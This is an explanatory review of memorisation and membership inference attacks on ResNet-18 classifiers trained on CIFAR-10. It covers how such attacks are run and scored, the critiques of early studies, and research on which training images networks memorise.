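# Memorisation and membership leakage in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10

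## The dataset, the network and the membership test

ResNet-18 is an 18-layer neural network that sorts images into classes, and CIFAR-10 is a public collection of 60,000 small labelled photographs. Researchers often train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to study memorisation and membership leakage. Memorisation is the extent to which a model's output on an image depends on that image having been in the training set. Membership leakage occurs when an outsider can work out from the model's outputs which images were in the training set. Researchers usually measure leakage with a membership inference attack, a method that guesses from the behaviour of a trained model (the target model) whether a given example was in the training set (a member) or outside it (a non-member).

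### CIFAR-10

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew CIFAR-10 from a much larger collection called 80 million tiny images. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, it dates from 2009 and was originally created to evaluate generative models. It soon became a standard benchmark for image classification. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers per image. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 6,000 images in each.

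Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes an official split of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with equal numbers from every class in both. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. The related CIFAR-100 dataset has the same number and size of images but divides them among 100 classes, so it has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. A network therefore has much less to generalise from in each CIFAR-100 class, and results from the two datasets are not interchangeable.

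### ResNet-18 and its relatives

ResNet-18 consists mostly of convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. In 2015, adding layers to a convolutional network often did not improve its accuracy. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one on CIFAR-10, even on the training images. They addressed this with the residual block, which takes an input x and computes F(x) + x, where F stands for two convolutional layers and a "shortcut" carries x around them. If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero.

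The 18 layers of ResNet-18 are one convolutional layer at the start, two convolutional layers in each of eight residual blocks, and a final layer that produces one score per class. The blocks form four stages with 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters, and each stage after the first halves the height and width of its input.

Kaiming He and colleagues built this network for ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million larger photographs, which they cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. Its first filter is 7 pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, which halves the image's width and height. A pooling step then halves them again by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. These steps reduce a 224-pixel image to 56 by 56, but they would reduce a CIFAR-10 image to 8 by 8 before the first residual block, which "seriously degrades performance" according to *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions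 of increasing complexity* (2022). The usual fix is to shrink the first filter to 3 pixels, move it one pixel at a time and drop the early pooling. With those changes, the same paper's ResNet-18 reached about 92% test accuracy. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still makes the same changes to the first filter and the pooling.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 has 11.17 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to *A Pre-defined Sparse Kernel Based Convolution for Deep CNNs* (2019). This is about 220 parameters per training image, which gives the network ample capacity to fit images individually. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) note that any sufficiently large network will eventually reach 100% training accuracy, and they cite earlier work in which standard networks fitted datasets with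 entirely random labels.

ResNets with similar names can be very different networks. He et al. also designed a separate series for CIFAR-10 with far fewer filters per layer, and its ResNet-20 has two more layers than ResNet-18 but roughly a fortieth of the parameters. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) started from this thinner series, multiplied the number of filters in every block by a widening factor k, and used fewer layers. They named these networks WRN-n-k, where n is the number of convolutional layers. The number of parameters grows with the square of k, so two Wide ResNets can differ greatly in size.

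| Network | Filters in each stage | Parameters | Parameters per CIFAR-10 training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 16, 32, 64 | 0.27 million | 5 |
| WRN-28-2 | 32, 64, 128 | 1.5 million | 30 |
| WRN-16-8 | 128, 256, 512 | 11.0 million | 220 |
| ResNet-18, small-image version | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 11.17 million | 223 |
| WRN-28-10 | 160, 320, 640 | 36.5 million | 730 |

### How training works

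The final layer gives ten raw scores, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. The number for a class is the model's confidence in that class. In classification, the measure of error used for training is nearly always the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

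Stochastic gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of images, works out how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss on them, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The ResNet-18 in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* trains for up to 200 epochs in batches of 128, which is typical. This repetition is the main reason the model tends to memorise its training images. A training image that the model already classifies correctly at 0.9 confidence still has some loss, so later epochs push the confidence towards 0.99 and beyond, without directly doing the same for images outside the training set.

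Several standard techniques work against the effect:

- Data augmentation alters the training images at random. He and colleagues padded each image by four pixels on every side, cut a random 32-by-32 window out of the result, and sometimes mirrored it. That allows 162 versions of each image, so a 200-epoch run uses any one version only about once.
- Weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step. A parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up.
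- Early stopping ends training when the loss on some held-back images no longer improves. A close variant runs the full schedule and then keeps whichever saved version did best on those images.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) class these as "anti-overfitting" techniques, along with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They point out that such techniques are standard in production because they also make a model more accurate on new data.

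### Overfitting, memorisation and leakage

Overfitting describes a model's average performance. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a large difference between a model's expected loss on fresh data and its expected loss on its training set. A common proxy is the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer residual network with 19.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Its training accuracy was above 99.9% and its test accuracy was 92.07%, compared with 93.57% for a 110-layer network with similar training error. They attributed the lower test accuracy to overfitting.

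Accuracy doesn't reflect how confident a model is in its correct answers. A model that gives the correct class a confidence of 0.999 for members and 0.8 for non-members classifies them all correctly, so it has no gap between training and test accuracy, yet its loss is more than 200 times as high on the non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore also track the loss ratio, which is the average test loss divided by the average training loss.

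*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of memorisation, which is the change in a model's prediction on a record caused by including that record in the training data. For example, a network has memorised a picture of an oddly angled ship if it classifies the picture correctly only after training on it. High confidence alone is not evidence of memorisation, because a network may recognise a certain frog whether or not it trained on that picture. To tell the cases apart, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and compare those that included the image with those that left it out.

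Membership leakage is what an attacker can learn from a model about which examples it was trained on. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for leakage but not necessary. To show that it is not necessary, they used a sabotaged training algorithm, which produces a model that generalises almost as well as before but reveals exact membership to anyone who knows how to query it. Ordinary training can produce a milder version of this. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues trained residual networks of about 1.5 million parameters on medical records and images, with explicit measures against overfitting. Attacks on these networks did little better than chance on average but were nearly perfect against a small number of patients. Because an attack with a low average success rate can still severely expose a few people, the choice of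 how to score it matters a good deal.

### The membership game

Yeom and colleagues set up the test as a game, and Carlini and colleagues adapted it. On CIFAR-10 it usually runs as follows:

1. The researchers pick a random half of the 50,000 training images and train the target model on those 25,000.
2. They flip a coin. On heads they draw an image from the 25,000 members, on tails from the 25,000 images they left out.
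3. They give the attacker the image and its correct label.
4. The attacker may send images to the model and read off its confidences, and may also use other data of the same kind. The attacker then guesses "member" or "non-member".
5. The attacker wins if the guess matches the coin.

In practice, researchers skip the coin flip and run the attack on all 50,000 images. The split between members and non-members must be random. If the two groups came from different sources, an attacker could tell them apart by appearance alone and learn nothing about the model. With a random split, the attack can succeed only by using the model. Splitting the data also leaves fewer images for training, which makes overfitting more likely. To reduce this effect, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, pool all 60,000 images and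 train their ResNet-18 models on 30,000.

The simplest attack, from Yeom and colleagues, classifies an image as a member if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. Its weakness is that an easy image, such as a plain photograph of a horse, will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

Shadow models, which an attacker trains to imitate the target on data whose membership the attacker knows, are one way around this problem. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced them in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They labelled each of the shadow models' outputs "in" or "out", trained a further classifier to tell the two apart, and applied it to the target's outputs. Carlini and colleagues use shadow models to examine each image individually. Each shadow model trains on a random half of the data, so for any one image, half of the models trained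 with it (IN models) and half trained without it (OUT models). The OUT models show how confident a network would be about that image if it had never trained on it.

### Scoring the attack

Most attacks give each image a score and flag it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. With 25,000 of each, an FPR of 0.1% means 25 wrong accusations, and a TPR of 10% means 2,500 members found. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when members and non-members are equally common, so 50% is what guessing would achieve. Here is that cautious attack beside an invented looser one:

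| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious attack | 2,500 | 25 | 10% | 0.1% | 55% |
| Loose attack | 15,000 | 10,000 | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The loose attack has the higher balanced accuracy, although two in five of the images it labels as members are not members. For the cautious attack, that share is about 1%, though it would be higher if members were a small minority of the images an attacker might test. The cautious attack is the greater threat to someone worried about their own record.

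Carlini and colleagues trained a ResNet on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images to 92% test accuracy, about 8 points below its training accuracy, and ran the simple loss-threshold attack on it. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, but it was poor at identifying members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates most likely to be members, only 48% were. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found no members at all. It could recognise non-members, because images with a very high loss are almost never from the training set.

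Another common summary is the AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Carlini and colleagues object that more than half of a typical AUC comes from thresholds no attacker would use, because they flag most non-members as members. They recommend reporting TPR at a very low FPR, and TPR at 0.1% FPR has since become the usual headline figure.

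### Why membership can matter

Learning that a certain picture of a frog was in a training set harms no one. But Shokri and colleagues point out that if a hospital trains a model only on patients with a particular disease, showing that someone's record was in the training set shows that the person has the disease. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues give the example of a published model that predicts from blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against cancer, where membership reveals a cancer diagnosis. They accept that membership may be harmless for a model trained on the general population.

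Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, think these attacks usually pose little danger. They argue that unless the training data cover a whole population, the attacker cannot be sure that a matching record belongs to the target and not to somebody similar, and that if the data do cover everyone, membership is no secret. This is a strong reason to doubt attacks that try to infer an unknown detail about a person from a partial record. It is weaker when the attacker already has the person's full record and everyone in the training set shares a diagnosis, because a confident answer about membership then reveals the person's diagnosis. Experiments are needed to find out how often attacks can give a confident answer, and running them on CIFAR-10 takes little compute.

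## Why CIFAR-10 and residual networks became the usual test

CIFAR-10 has been used to test membership inference since the first such attack on deep neural networks. Shokri and colleagues attacked models built by commercial services from Google and Amazon, which trained on a customer's data without revealing their method. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained the target models themselves, so they could measure how the attack's success changed with the amount of training data.

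### The first two attacks

The shadow-model attack of Shokri et al. assumes that models trained in similar ways on similar data will respond alike to their own training images. For the CIFAR datasets, they trained 100 shadow models on images outside the target's training set, then ran each model on its own training images and an equal number of others. Because a network's confidences depend heavily on an image's true class, they trained a separate classifier for each class to predict whether an image had been in the training set.

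The target model was much smaller than a ResNet-18. It had two convolutional layers and one further hidden layer of 128 units, and trained on between 2,500 and 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 15,000 images, its test accuracy was only 60%. The equivalent CIFAR-100 model, trained on 29,540 images, reached 20%. Shokri and colleagues called these models heavily overfitted.

The attack found nearly all the members. Its precision is the share of flagged images that are members. On CIFAR-10, the median precision across the ten classes fell from 78% with 2,500 training images to 71% with 15,000. On CIFAR-100, the median never fell below 97%.

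Yeom and colleagues showed that an attacker could do almost as well as the shadow-model attack on CIFAR-10 with far less work. Their attack classifies an image as a training member if its loss is below the average training loss, a figure that developers often publish. It needs one query to the target model and no shadow models. A few badly fitted images raise the average, so more than 99% of members fall below it. The attack's precision on CIFAR-10 was 69.4%, compared with the 72–74% they quote for the shadow-model attack.

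Their targets were also small convolutional networks, each trained on 7,500 images. Networks of this design could overfit badly. In the separate experiment with a sabotaged training algorithm, the generalisation gap reached 52 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 82 on CIFAR-100.

The attacks raise many false alarms even at these levels of precision. An attack that flags every member with 71% precision also flags 29 non-members for every 71 members. Both teams tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, so its false positive rate is 29/71, or about 41%. The last column below uses the same calculation.

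| Attack | Dataset | Training images | Precision | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 78% | 28% |
| Shadow models | CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 71% | 41% |
| Shadow models | CIFAR-100 | 29,540 | 97% | 3% |
| Loss threshold | CIFAR-10 | 7,500 | 69.4% | 44% |
| Loss threshold | CIFAR-100 | 7,500 | 87.4% | 14% |

Carlini and colleagues later ran both attacks on a CIFAR-10 residual network with 100% training accuracy and about 90% test accuracy. The shadow-model attack reached a balanced accuracy of 59.6%, compared with 59.4% for the loss threshold, so the hundreds of extra models helped the attacker very little.

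### False alarms and overfitted targets

Rezaei and Liu (2021), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, criticised how researchers reported membership inference results. Many papers left out the target model's training and test accuracy. Of the few that included them, some reported attacks on models with generalisation gaps of more than 35, 50 or 80 points. Nobody would deploy such a model, so a successful attack on it is weak evidence about the models people use. None of the papers Rezaei and Liu examined gave a false positive rate.

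Researchers often ran their attacks on CIFAR's official training and test sets, which contain five members for every non-member, and this mix inflated the attacks' precision. An attack that labels every image a member has a precision of 83% on it. Rezaei and Liu reproduced a published attack on a CIFAR-100 residual network (95.8% training accuracy, 74.1% test accuracy) and measured a precision of 87%, only slightly better. When they changed the mix to one member for every five non-members, the attack's precision fell to 21%. Its false positive rate was about 64% in both cases.

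In their own experiments, Rezaei and Liu gave the attacker more help than a real one could expect: full access to the network's internals, unlimited queries, and the true membership of up to 80% of the images. They then trained several kinds of attack model to classify the remaining images and reported the best results. For the CIFAR targets, Rezaei and Liu used trained networks that other people had shared, so that readers could compare results across papers and the researchers' own training choices could not bias the outcome. AlexNet is an older convolutional network, and DenseNet is a newer design in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers.

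| Dataset and network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Balanced accuracy of attack | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 91.8% | 77.2% | 57.4% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 99.4% | 93.9% | 54.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 100.0% | 95.5% | 56.1% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 92.5% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 95.8% | 74.1% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100.0% | 82.8% | 66.7% | 65.0% |

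On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the attack's balanced accuracy was 54.1%, barely better than the 52.6% from a naive rule that labels every image the target classifies correctly as a member. The attack relied mostly on the target's mistakes. Among correctly classified images, the target's average confidence was 99.1% for members and 98.0% for non-members, and the attack's balanced accuracy dropped to 51.8%.

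Rezaei and Liu also tried signals other than confidence, including how far they had to alter an image before the predicted class changed, and how steeply the loss changed when they slightly altered the image or the network's parameters. They concluded from all these tests that attacks could not combine high accuracy with few false alarms.

One of Rezaei and Liu's own results fits that conclusion poorly. On images that the CIFAR-100 DenseNet classified correctly, an attack based on how the loss responds to changes in the image had a balanced accuracy of 70% and a false positive rate of 6%, which implies that it found nearly half the members. The CIFAR-10 result fits better, since the same attack on the DenseNet had a balanced accuracy of only 54% and a false positive rate of 13%. But these figures are averages, and they allowed that attacks might do better on outliers.

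In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) built a wrapper for existing attacks that is meant to keep the expected share of non-members among the flagged images below a level the attacker chooses. The wrapper compares each image's score with the scores of known non-members to estimate how often a non-member would look at least as much like a member. It then corrects for all these estimates relying on the same comparison images. The method assumes that the attacker has other data from the same distribution as the target's training set, which is easy to arrange on CIFAR-10.

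### Why the pairing lasted

After critics pointed out that the models attacked in early papers were inaccurate, residual networks were an obvious replacement because they stay accurate even when trained on half the usual data. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier papers often attacked models with two to five times the error rates of the ones they used themselves.

Residual networks also train quickly on such small images. Carlini and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 model in six minutes. At that speed, the 256 shadow models in their main attack take about 26 hours to train one after another, and they could use the same models to test every image in the dataset. They could therefore repeat each CIFAR attack ten times. On ImageNet, where they trained each model on roughly half a million photographs, they used only 64 shadow models and did not repeat the attack.

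Short training times make it practical to study some questions that would otherwise take too much computing time. Jebreel and Sánchez ran an entire attack procedure 12 times, with identical settings and different random seeds, to test whether the attack picked out the same images each time. Each run used 256 ResNet-18 models, for a total of 3,072. At six minutes per model, training them all would take nearly 13 days of continuous work on one machine.

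In the early experiments, leakage on CIFAR-10 also fell between that on MNIST and CIFAR-100, which left room for a better attack to show an improvement. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the shadow-model attack had a precision of 51.7% and the loss threshold 50.5%, so there was almost nothing to detect. On CIFAR-100, the shadow-model attack's precision was already close to perfect. Better-trained networks still leaked. Jebreel and Sánchez chose CIFAR-10 partly because Carlini and colleagues had found it vulnerable despite a small gap between training and test accuracy.

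Each study also made it easier to do the next one on the same data. Anyone can download the images, and many people have shared trained networks and code. Rezaei and Liu found two earlier papers with public code, so they could run both on CIFAR-10 and check the false positive rates. Carlini and colleagues also published their code, and Jebreel and Sánchez copied the Carlini training setup as a baseline. Microsoft's public membership inference contest, MICO, had a CIFAR-10 track. Researchers with a new attack need earlier results to compare it with, and many of those results are on CIFAR-10.

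Researchers still regularly test residual networks on CIFAR-10. Jebreel and Sánchez's baseline ResNet-18 reaches 99.94% training accuracy and 93.63% test accuracy, compared with 60% for the first CIFAR-10 target model. Rahmani and colleagues also used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in their 2026 study.

In *Res-MIA*, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026) attacked a ResNet-18 trained by federated learning, in which several parties train on their own data and share only model updates. They divided the 50,000 training images among ten simulated parties, and the model reached a test accuracy of about 85%. Their attack halves an image's resolution five times, until a single colour is left, and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. They expected confidence to fall faster on members, because a model that has memorised an image relies more on its fine detail. On 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members,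 the attack had an AUC of 88%, compared with 75% for a simple threshold on confidence.

This is a large improvement for an attack that needs no shadow models. However, in the strictest comparison they report, the false positive rate was 19% at a true positive rate of 80%. That is far above the 0.1% that Carlini and colleagues recommend, so the result does not show that the attack can identify any training example with confidence. Five years after Rezaei and Liu's complaint, researchers still score attacks on the same network and dataset differently, which limits how far their results can be compared.

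### The dispute over purchase and hospital records

Some datasets are much closer than CIFAR-10 to the private records people worry about, which is the obvious objection to using it. Shokri and colleagues prepared two that later papers used heavily. Purchase contains 197,324 shopping histories, each with 600 yes-or-no entries showing whether the person bought a given product. Texas contains 67,330 hospital stays, each with 6,170 yes-or-no entries on such things as diagnoses and causes of injury, and the model has to predict which of 100 common procedures the patient underwent.

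Carlini and colleagues describe Purchase and Texas as toy datasets and argue that they are "too simple to have generalizable lessons". They think it matters more that a dataset reveals interesting properties of machine learning than that its subject is private. They put their Purchase and Texas results in an appendix and encouraged others to leave such results out altogether. Jebreel and Sánchez cite this argument but keep the 100-class version of Purchase "for completeness".

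There is good reason to agree with them about Purchase. Its classes are not facts about the shoppers. Shokri and colleagues created them by running a clustering algorithm on the records, so the network's task is to recover groups that an algorithm has already found in the same 600 entries. The number of groups was also a free choice, and it had an enormous effect. Against models trained by Google's service on 10,000 records, with training accuracies of at least 99.9%, the results were:

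| Number of Purchase classes | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 65.9% | 93.5% |

The same shopping histories could therefore look almost perfectly safe or almost completely exposed, depending on how the researchers had grouped them. The amount of training data probably mattered too. Jebreel and Sánchez trained a different network on about half of all the records, and on the 100-class version it reached 99.7% training accuracy and 94.9% test accuracy.

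The case against Texas is weaker because its labels are real medical procedures and the task is hard. Google's service reached only 66.8% training accuracy and 51.7% test accuracy, and an attack on that model had a precision of 65.7%. The simplicity of either dataset also doesn't show that results from photographs apply to medical records. CIFAR-10 is better for studying how image classifiers memorise, but measuring the risk to patients requires testing models trained on patient data, as Knolle and colleagues have done.

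### What the choice builds in

CIFAR-10 images are not sensitive, so experiments on them can measure only whether an attacker can detect membership, not whether detection would harm anyone.

Every CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, whereas classes in real data are rarely equal in size. Shokri and colleagues found that attacks were generally less precise on classes that made up a larger share of the training data. In their purchase data, some classes had fewer than 30 of the 10,000 training records. A standard CIFAR-10 experiment therefore cannot show how much worse leakage might be for a small group, such as patients with a rare disease, although unusual images within a class are the nearest equivalent to such a group.

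Members and non-members come from the same source, as a fair test requires, but this also lets the attacker train shadow models on data that match the target's almost perfectly. In Carlini and colleagues' main experiments, the shadow models shared some training images with the target, although the attack worked just as well in a further test without overlap.

A real attacker may have to use worse data. Shokri and colleagues found on other datasets that this weakened the attack, but it still worked. On the 100-class purchase data, precision fell from 93.5% when the shadow models trained on real records to 79.5% when they trained on artificial ones, made by drawing each of the 600 entries independently at its usual frequency. On a dataset of places people had visited, replacing a fifth of the entries with random values lowered precision from 67.8% to 61.3%. Artificial data may be harder to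 produce for images, because Shokri and colleagues warn that another of their methods, which searches for inputs that the target classifies confidently, may fail on high-resolution pictures.

CIFAR-10 contains near-duplicates and some mislabelled images. Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler found in *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2020) that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images, and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. A model may be very confident about such a test image because it trained on the near-copy. If an attack then flags the image as a member, the researchers count a false alarm, even though the model learned from almost the same picture.

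About 330 of the 10,000 test images (3.3%) have duplicates in the training set. That is a small share, but when the test images serve as non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% allows only ten false alarms. Splitting the data at random does not solve the problem, because one copy of an image can end up among the members and the other among the non-members. Barz and Denzler released ciFAIR-10, a corrected test set that replaces the duplicates with new images. It helps when researchers use the official test images as non-members, but not when they split the training images into members and non-members.

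## Which training images a classifier memorises

Standard networks can memorise the entire CIFAR-10 training set. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of every training image with a random class. The images then gave no clue to their labels, so a network could fit the training set only by memorising it. They switched off data augmentation and weight decay, and used the same settings for random labels as for real ones.

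| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers, no convolutions | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |

None of these networks is a ResNet, and all have fewer than 40 parameters per training image, compared with about 220 for ResNet-18. They took only a small multiple of the usual training time to fit the random labels. With weight decay turned back on, Inception still fitted the random labels, but AlexNet did not.

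The experiment proves that such networks can memorise the whole dataset, and that perfect training accuracy is not evidence that a network has learned anything general. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) draws the narrow conclusion that the training procedure still works even when test accuracy is no better than guessing. But the experiment doesn't show how much a network memorises when the labels are real and it can rely on patterns that many images share. Answering that question requires a measure of memorisation for individual images.

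### The memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines an image's memorisation score as the probability that a network classifies it correctly when the image is in the training set, minus the probability when it is not. Both probabilities are over repeated training runs with different random starting parameters. If 95% of networks trained with an image classify it correctly, and 20% of networks trained without it do, its score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. An image that every network classifies correctly either way scores 0. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised if its score is above some fixed level, such as 0.5.

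Feldman also showed that the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap. In the random-label experiment, the small Inception network's average score was therefore roughly 0.90 on random labels and 0.14 on real ones, so it memorised far less when the labels followed a pattern it could learn. Jebreel and Sánchez's baseline ResNet-18 has a gap of 6.3 points, so its average score is about 0.06. That could mean that 6% of the images have scores near 1, or that many more have small scores.

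Directly estimating one image's score to within about 0.1 would take around 100 networks trained without that image. Doing this for all 50,000 images would take about 5 million networks, which is impractical. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so that every run contributed to every image's estimate. They trained 4,000 networks each on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, so each CIFAR-100 image was in about 2,800 of the training sets and absent from about 1,200.

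Feldman and Zhang's main CIFAR-100 and ImageNet results come from ResNet-50, a deeper network in the same family as ResNet-18, and they did not test CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-100 networks averaged 72.3% test accuracy, and 18,099 of the 50,000 training images (36%) had memorisation scores above 0.25. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. When they repeated the measurement with ResNet-18, an Inception network and a DenseNet, they found largely the same images, and the differences between networks corresponded closely to the differences in their accuracy.

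The share on CIFAR-10 must be smaller. If the average score is 0.06 and no score is negative, at most about a quarter of the images can score above 0.25.

As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on the random subsets. Only 38 images then scored above 0.25. The frozen layers had already been trained on every image and evidently held nearly all of the memorised information.

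### Why rare images may need memorising

Feldman's explanation for this memorisation starts from the fact that a class such as "bird" is a mixture of smaller groups, including different species, close-ups, and birds in foliage or against the sky. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail, so a training set will include many groups represented by a single picture.

Suppose a network cannot classify a group of images reliably until it has trained on at least one example from that group. If a group with one training example makes up about 1/n of all images, where n is the number of training images, memorising that example improves accuracy on roughly 1/n of future images. If the group is far rarer, memorising its example improves accuracy by almost nothing. A single image is not enough to tell which kind of group it came from, so a training procedure has to memorise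 both kinds to achieve the best accuracy.

Fitting rare training images poorly can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Feldman analysed a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training images, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training images are then the only ones from their groups. A learner that fits these images poorly loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best possible method has an error of about 15% on this problem.

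The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled images. If an image is the only one of its kind, its label is the best available guess, even though it may be wrong. But memorising a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm when many similar images are labelled correctly.

Feldman and Zhang measured how much more often networks classified each test image correctly when a particular training image was in the training set. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 different test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair.

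They then removed the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the dataset, and retrained ResNet-50 on the rest. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

Part of that benefit is an artefact of how CIFAR-100 was collected. When the effect was above 40 points, the two pictures in the pair were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. However, more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs were similar-looking pictures from different sets.

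### How well the argument has held up

Feldman and Zhang found a smaller effect on ImageNet. About 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3, and removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for an equal number of random images. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) ranked ImageNet images by an estimate of how strongly each one affects the network's prediction for that same image. Removing the lowest-ranked images, which a network hardly needs to memorise, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy more than removing the highest-ranked. Most of the accuracy therefore does not come from memorised images. This is consistent with Feldman's argument that memorising rare images adds accuracy, since he did not claim that they matter more than common ones.

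According to *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), networks often learn a simple rule that fits most of the data and memorise the exceptions. This is harmful when the rule is based on a coincidence. For example, if nearly every ship in a training set is on blue water, a network could learn to look for blue water and memorise the few ships in dry dock. Its training loss would be close to zero, so further training would do little to teach it the shape of a ship, and it would fail on new pictures of ships in dock.

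The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) notes that some memorised examples are noise, while others are so rare that no test image resembles them. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), points out that Feldman's model assumes a particular kind of data distribution, and that memorising may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

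The argument also has support from a model trained without labels. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) trained a small vision transformer on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, then tested how useful its internal features were for classifying CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a third dataset. Removing the most memorised training images lowered accuracy on all three more than removing random ones did. The study used a different network, and it defined memorisation differently because there are no correct answers to count without labels.

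The evidence that memorising some training images improves accuracy is good, and it is strongest on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has ten times as many training images per class, so it should have fewer images that are the only one of their kind.

### Images that a network forgets

The most direct evidence on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 comes from *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, by Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018). They checked each training image every time it came up, and counted a forgetting event whenever the network misclassified an image it had classified correctly the time before. Their ResNet-18 reached 96.0% test accuracy, helped by cutout augmentation, which blanks out a random square of each image.

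Toneva and colleagues found that, across five runs, the network learned 15,628 of the 50,000 training images (31.3%) and never forgot them. These were obvious pictures, such as a plane in a clear sky. The images it forgot most often were ambiguous or unusual. When the researchers gave 20% of the images random labels, the network forgot those images most often, and forgot each of them at least once.

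Forgetting is not the same as memorisation. It describes how a network's answer changes during training, not what would have happened without the image, and Feldman and Zhang say that the two are not directly related. But it allows a similar test of which images matter:

- Removing the 30% of images that the network forgot least left test accuracy about the same, and removing 35% cost less than 0.2 points. Removing random images lowered accuracy quickly.
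- Removing 5,000 images at a time generally did more harm the more often the network had forgotten them. The harm eased for the most forgotten images of all, some of which may be mislabelled.
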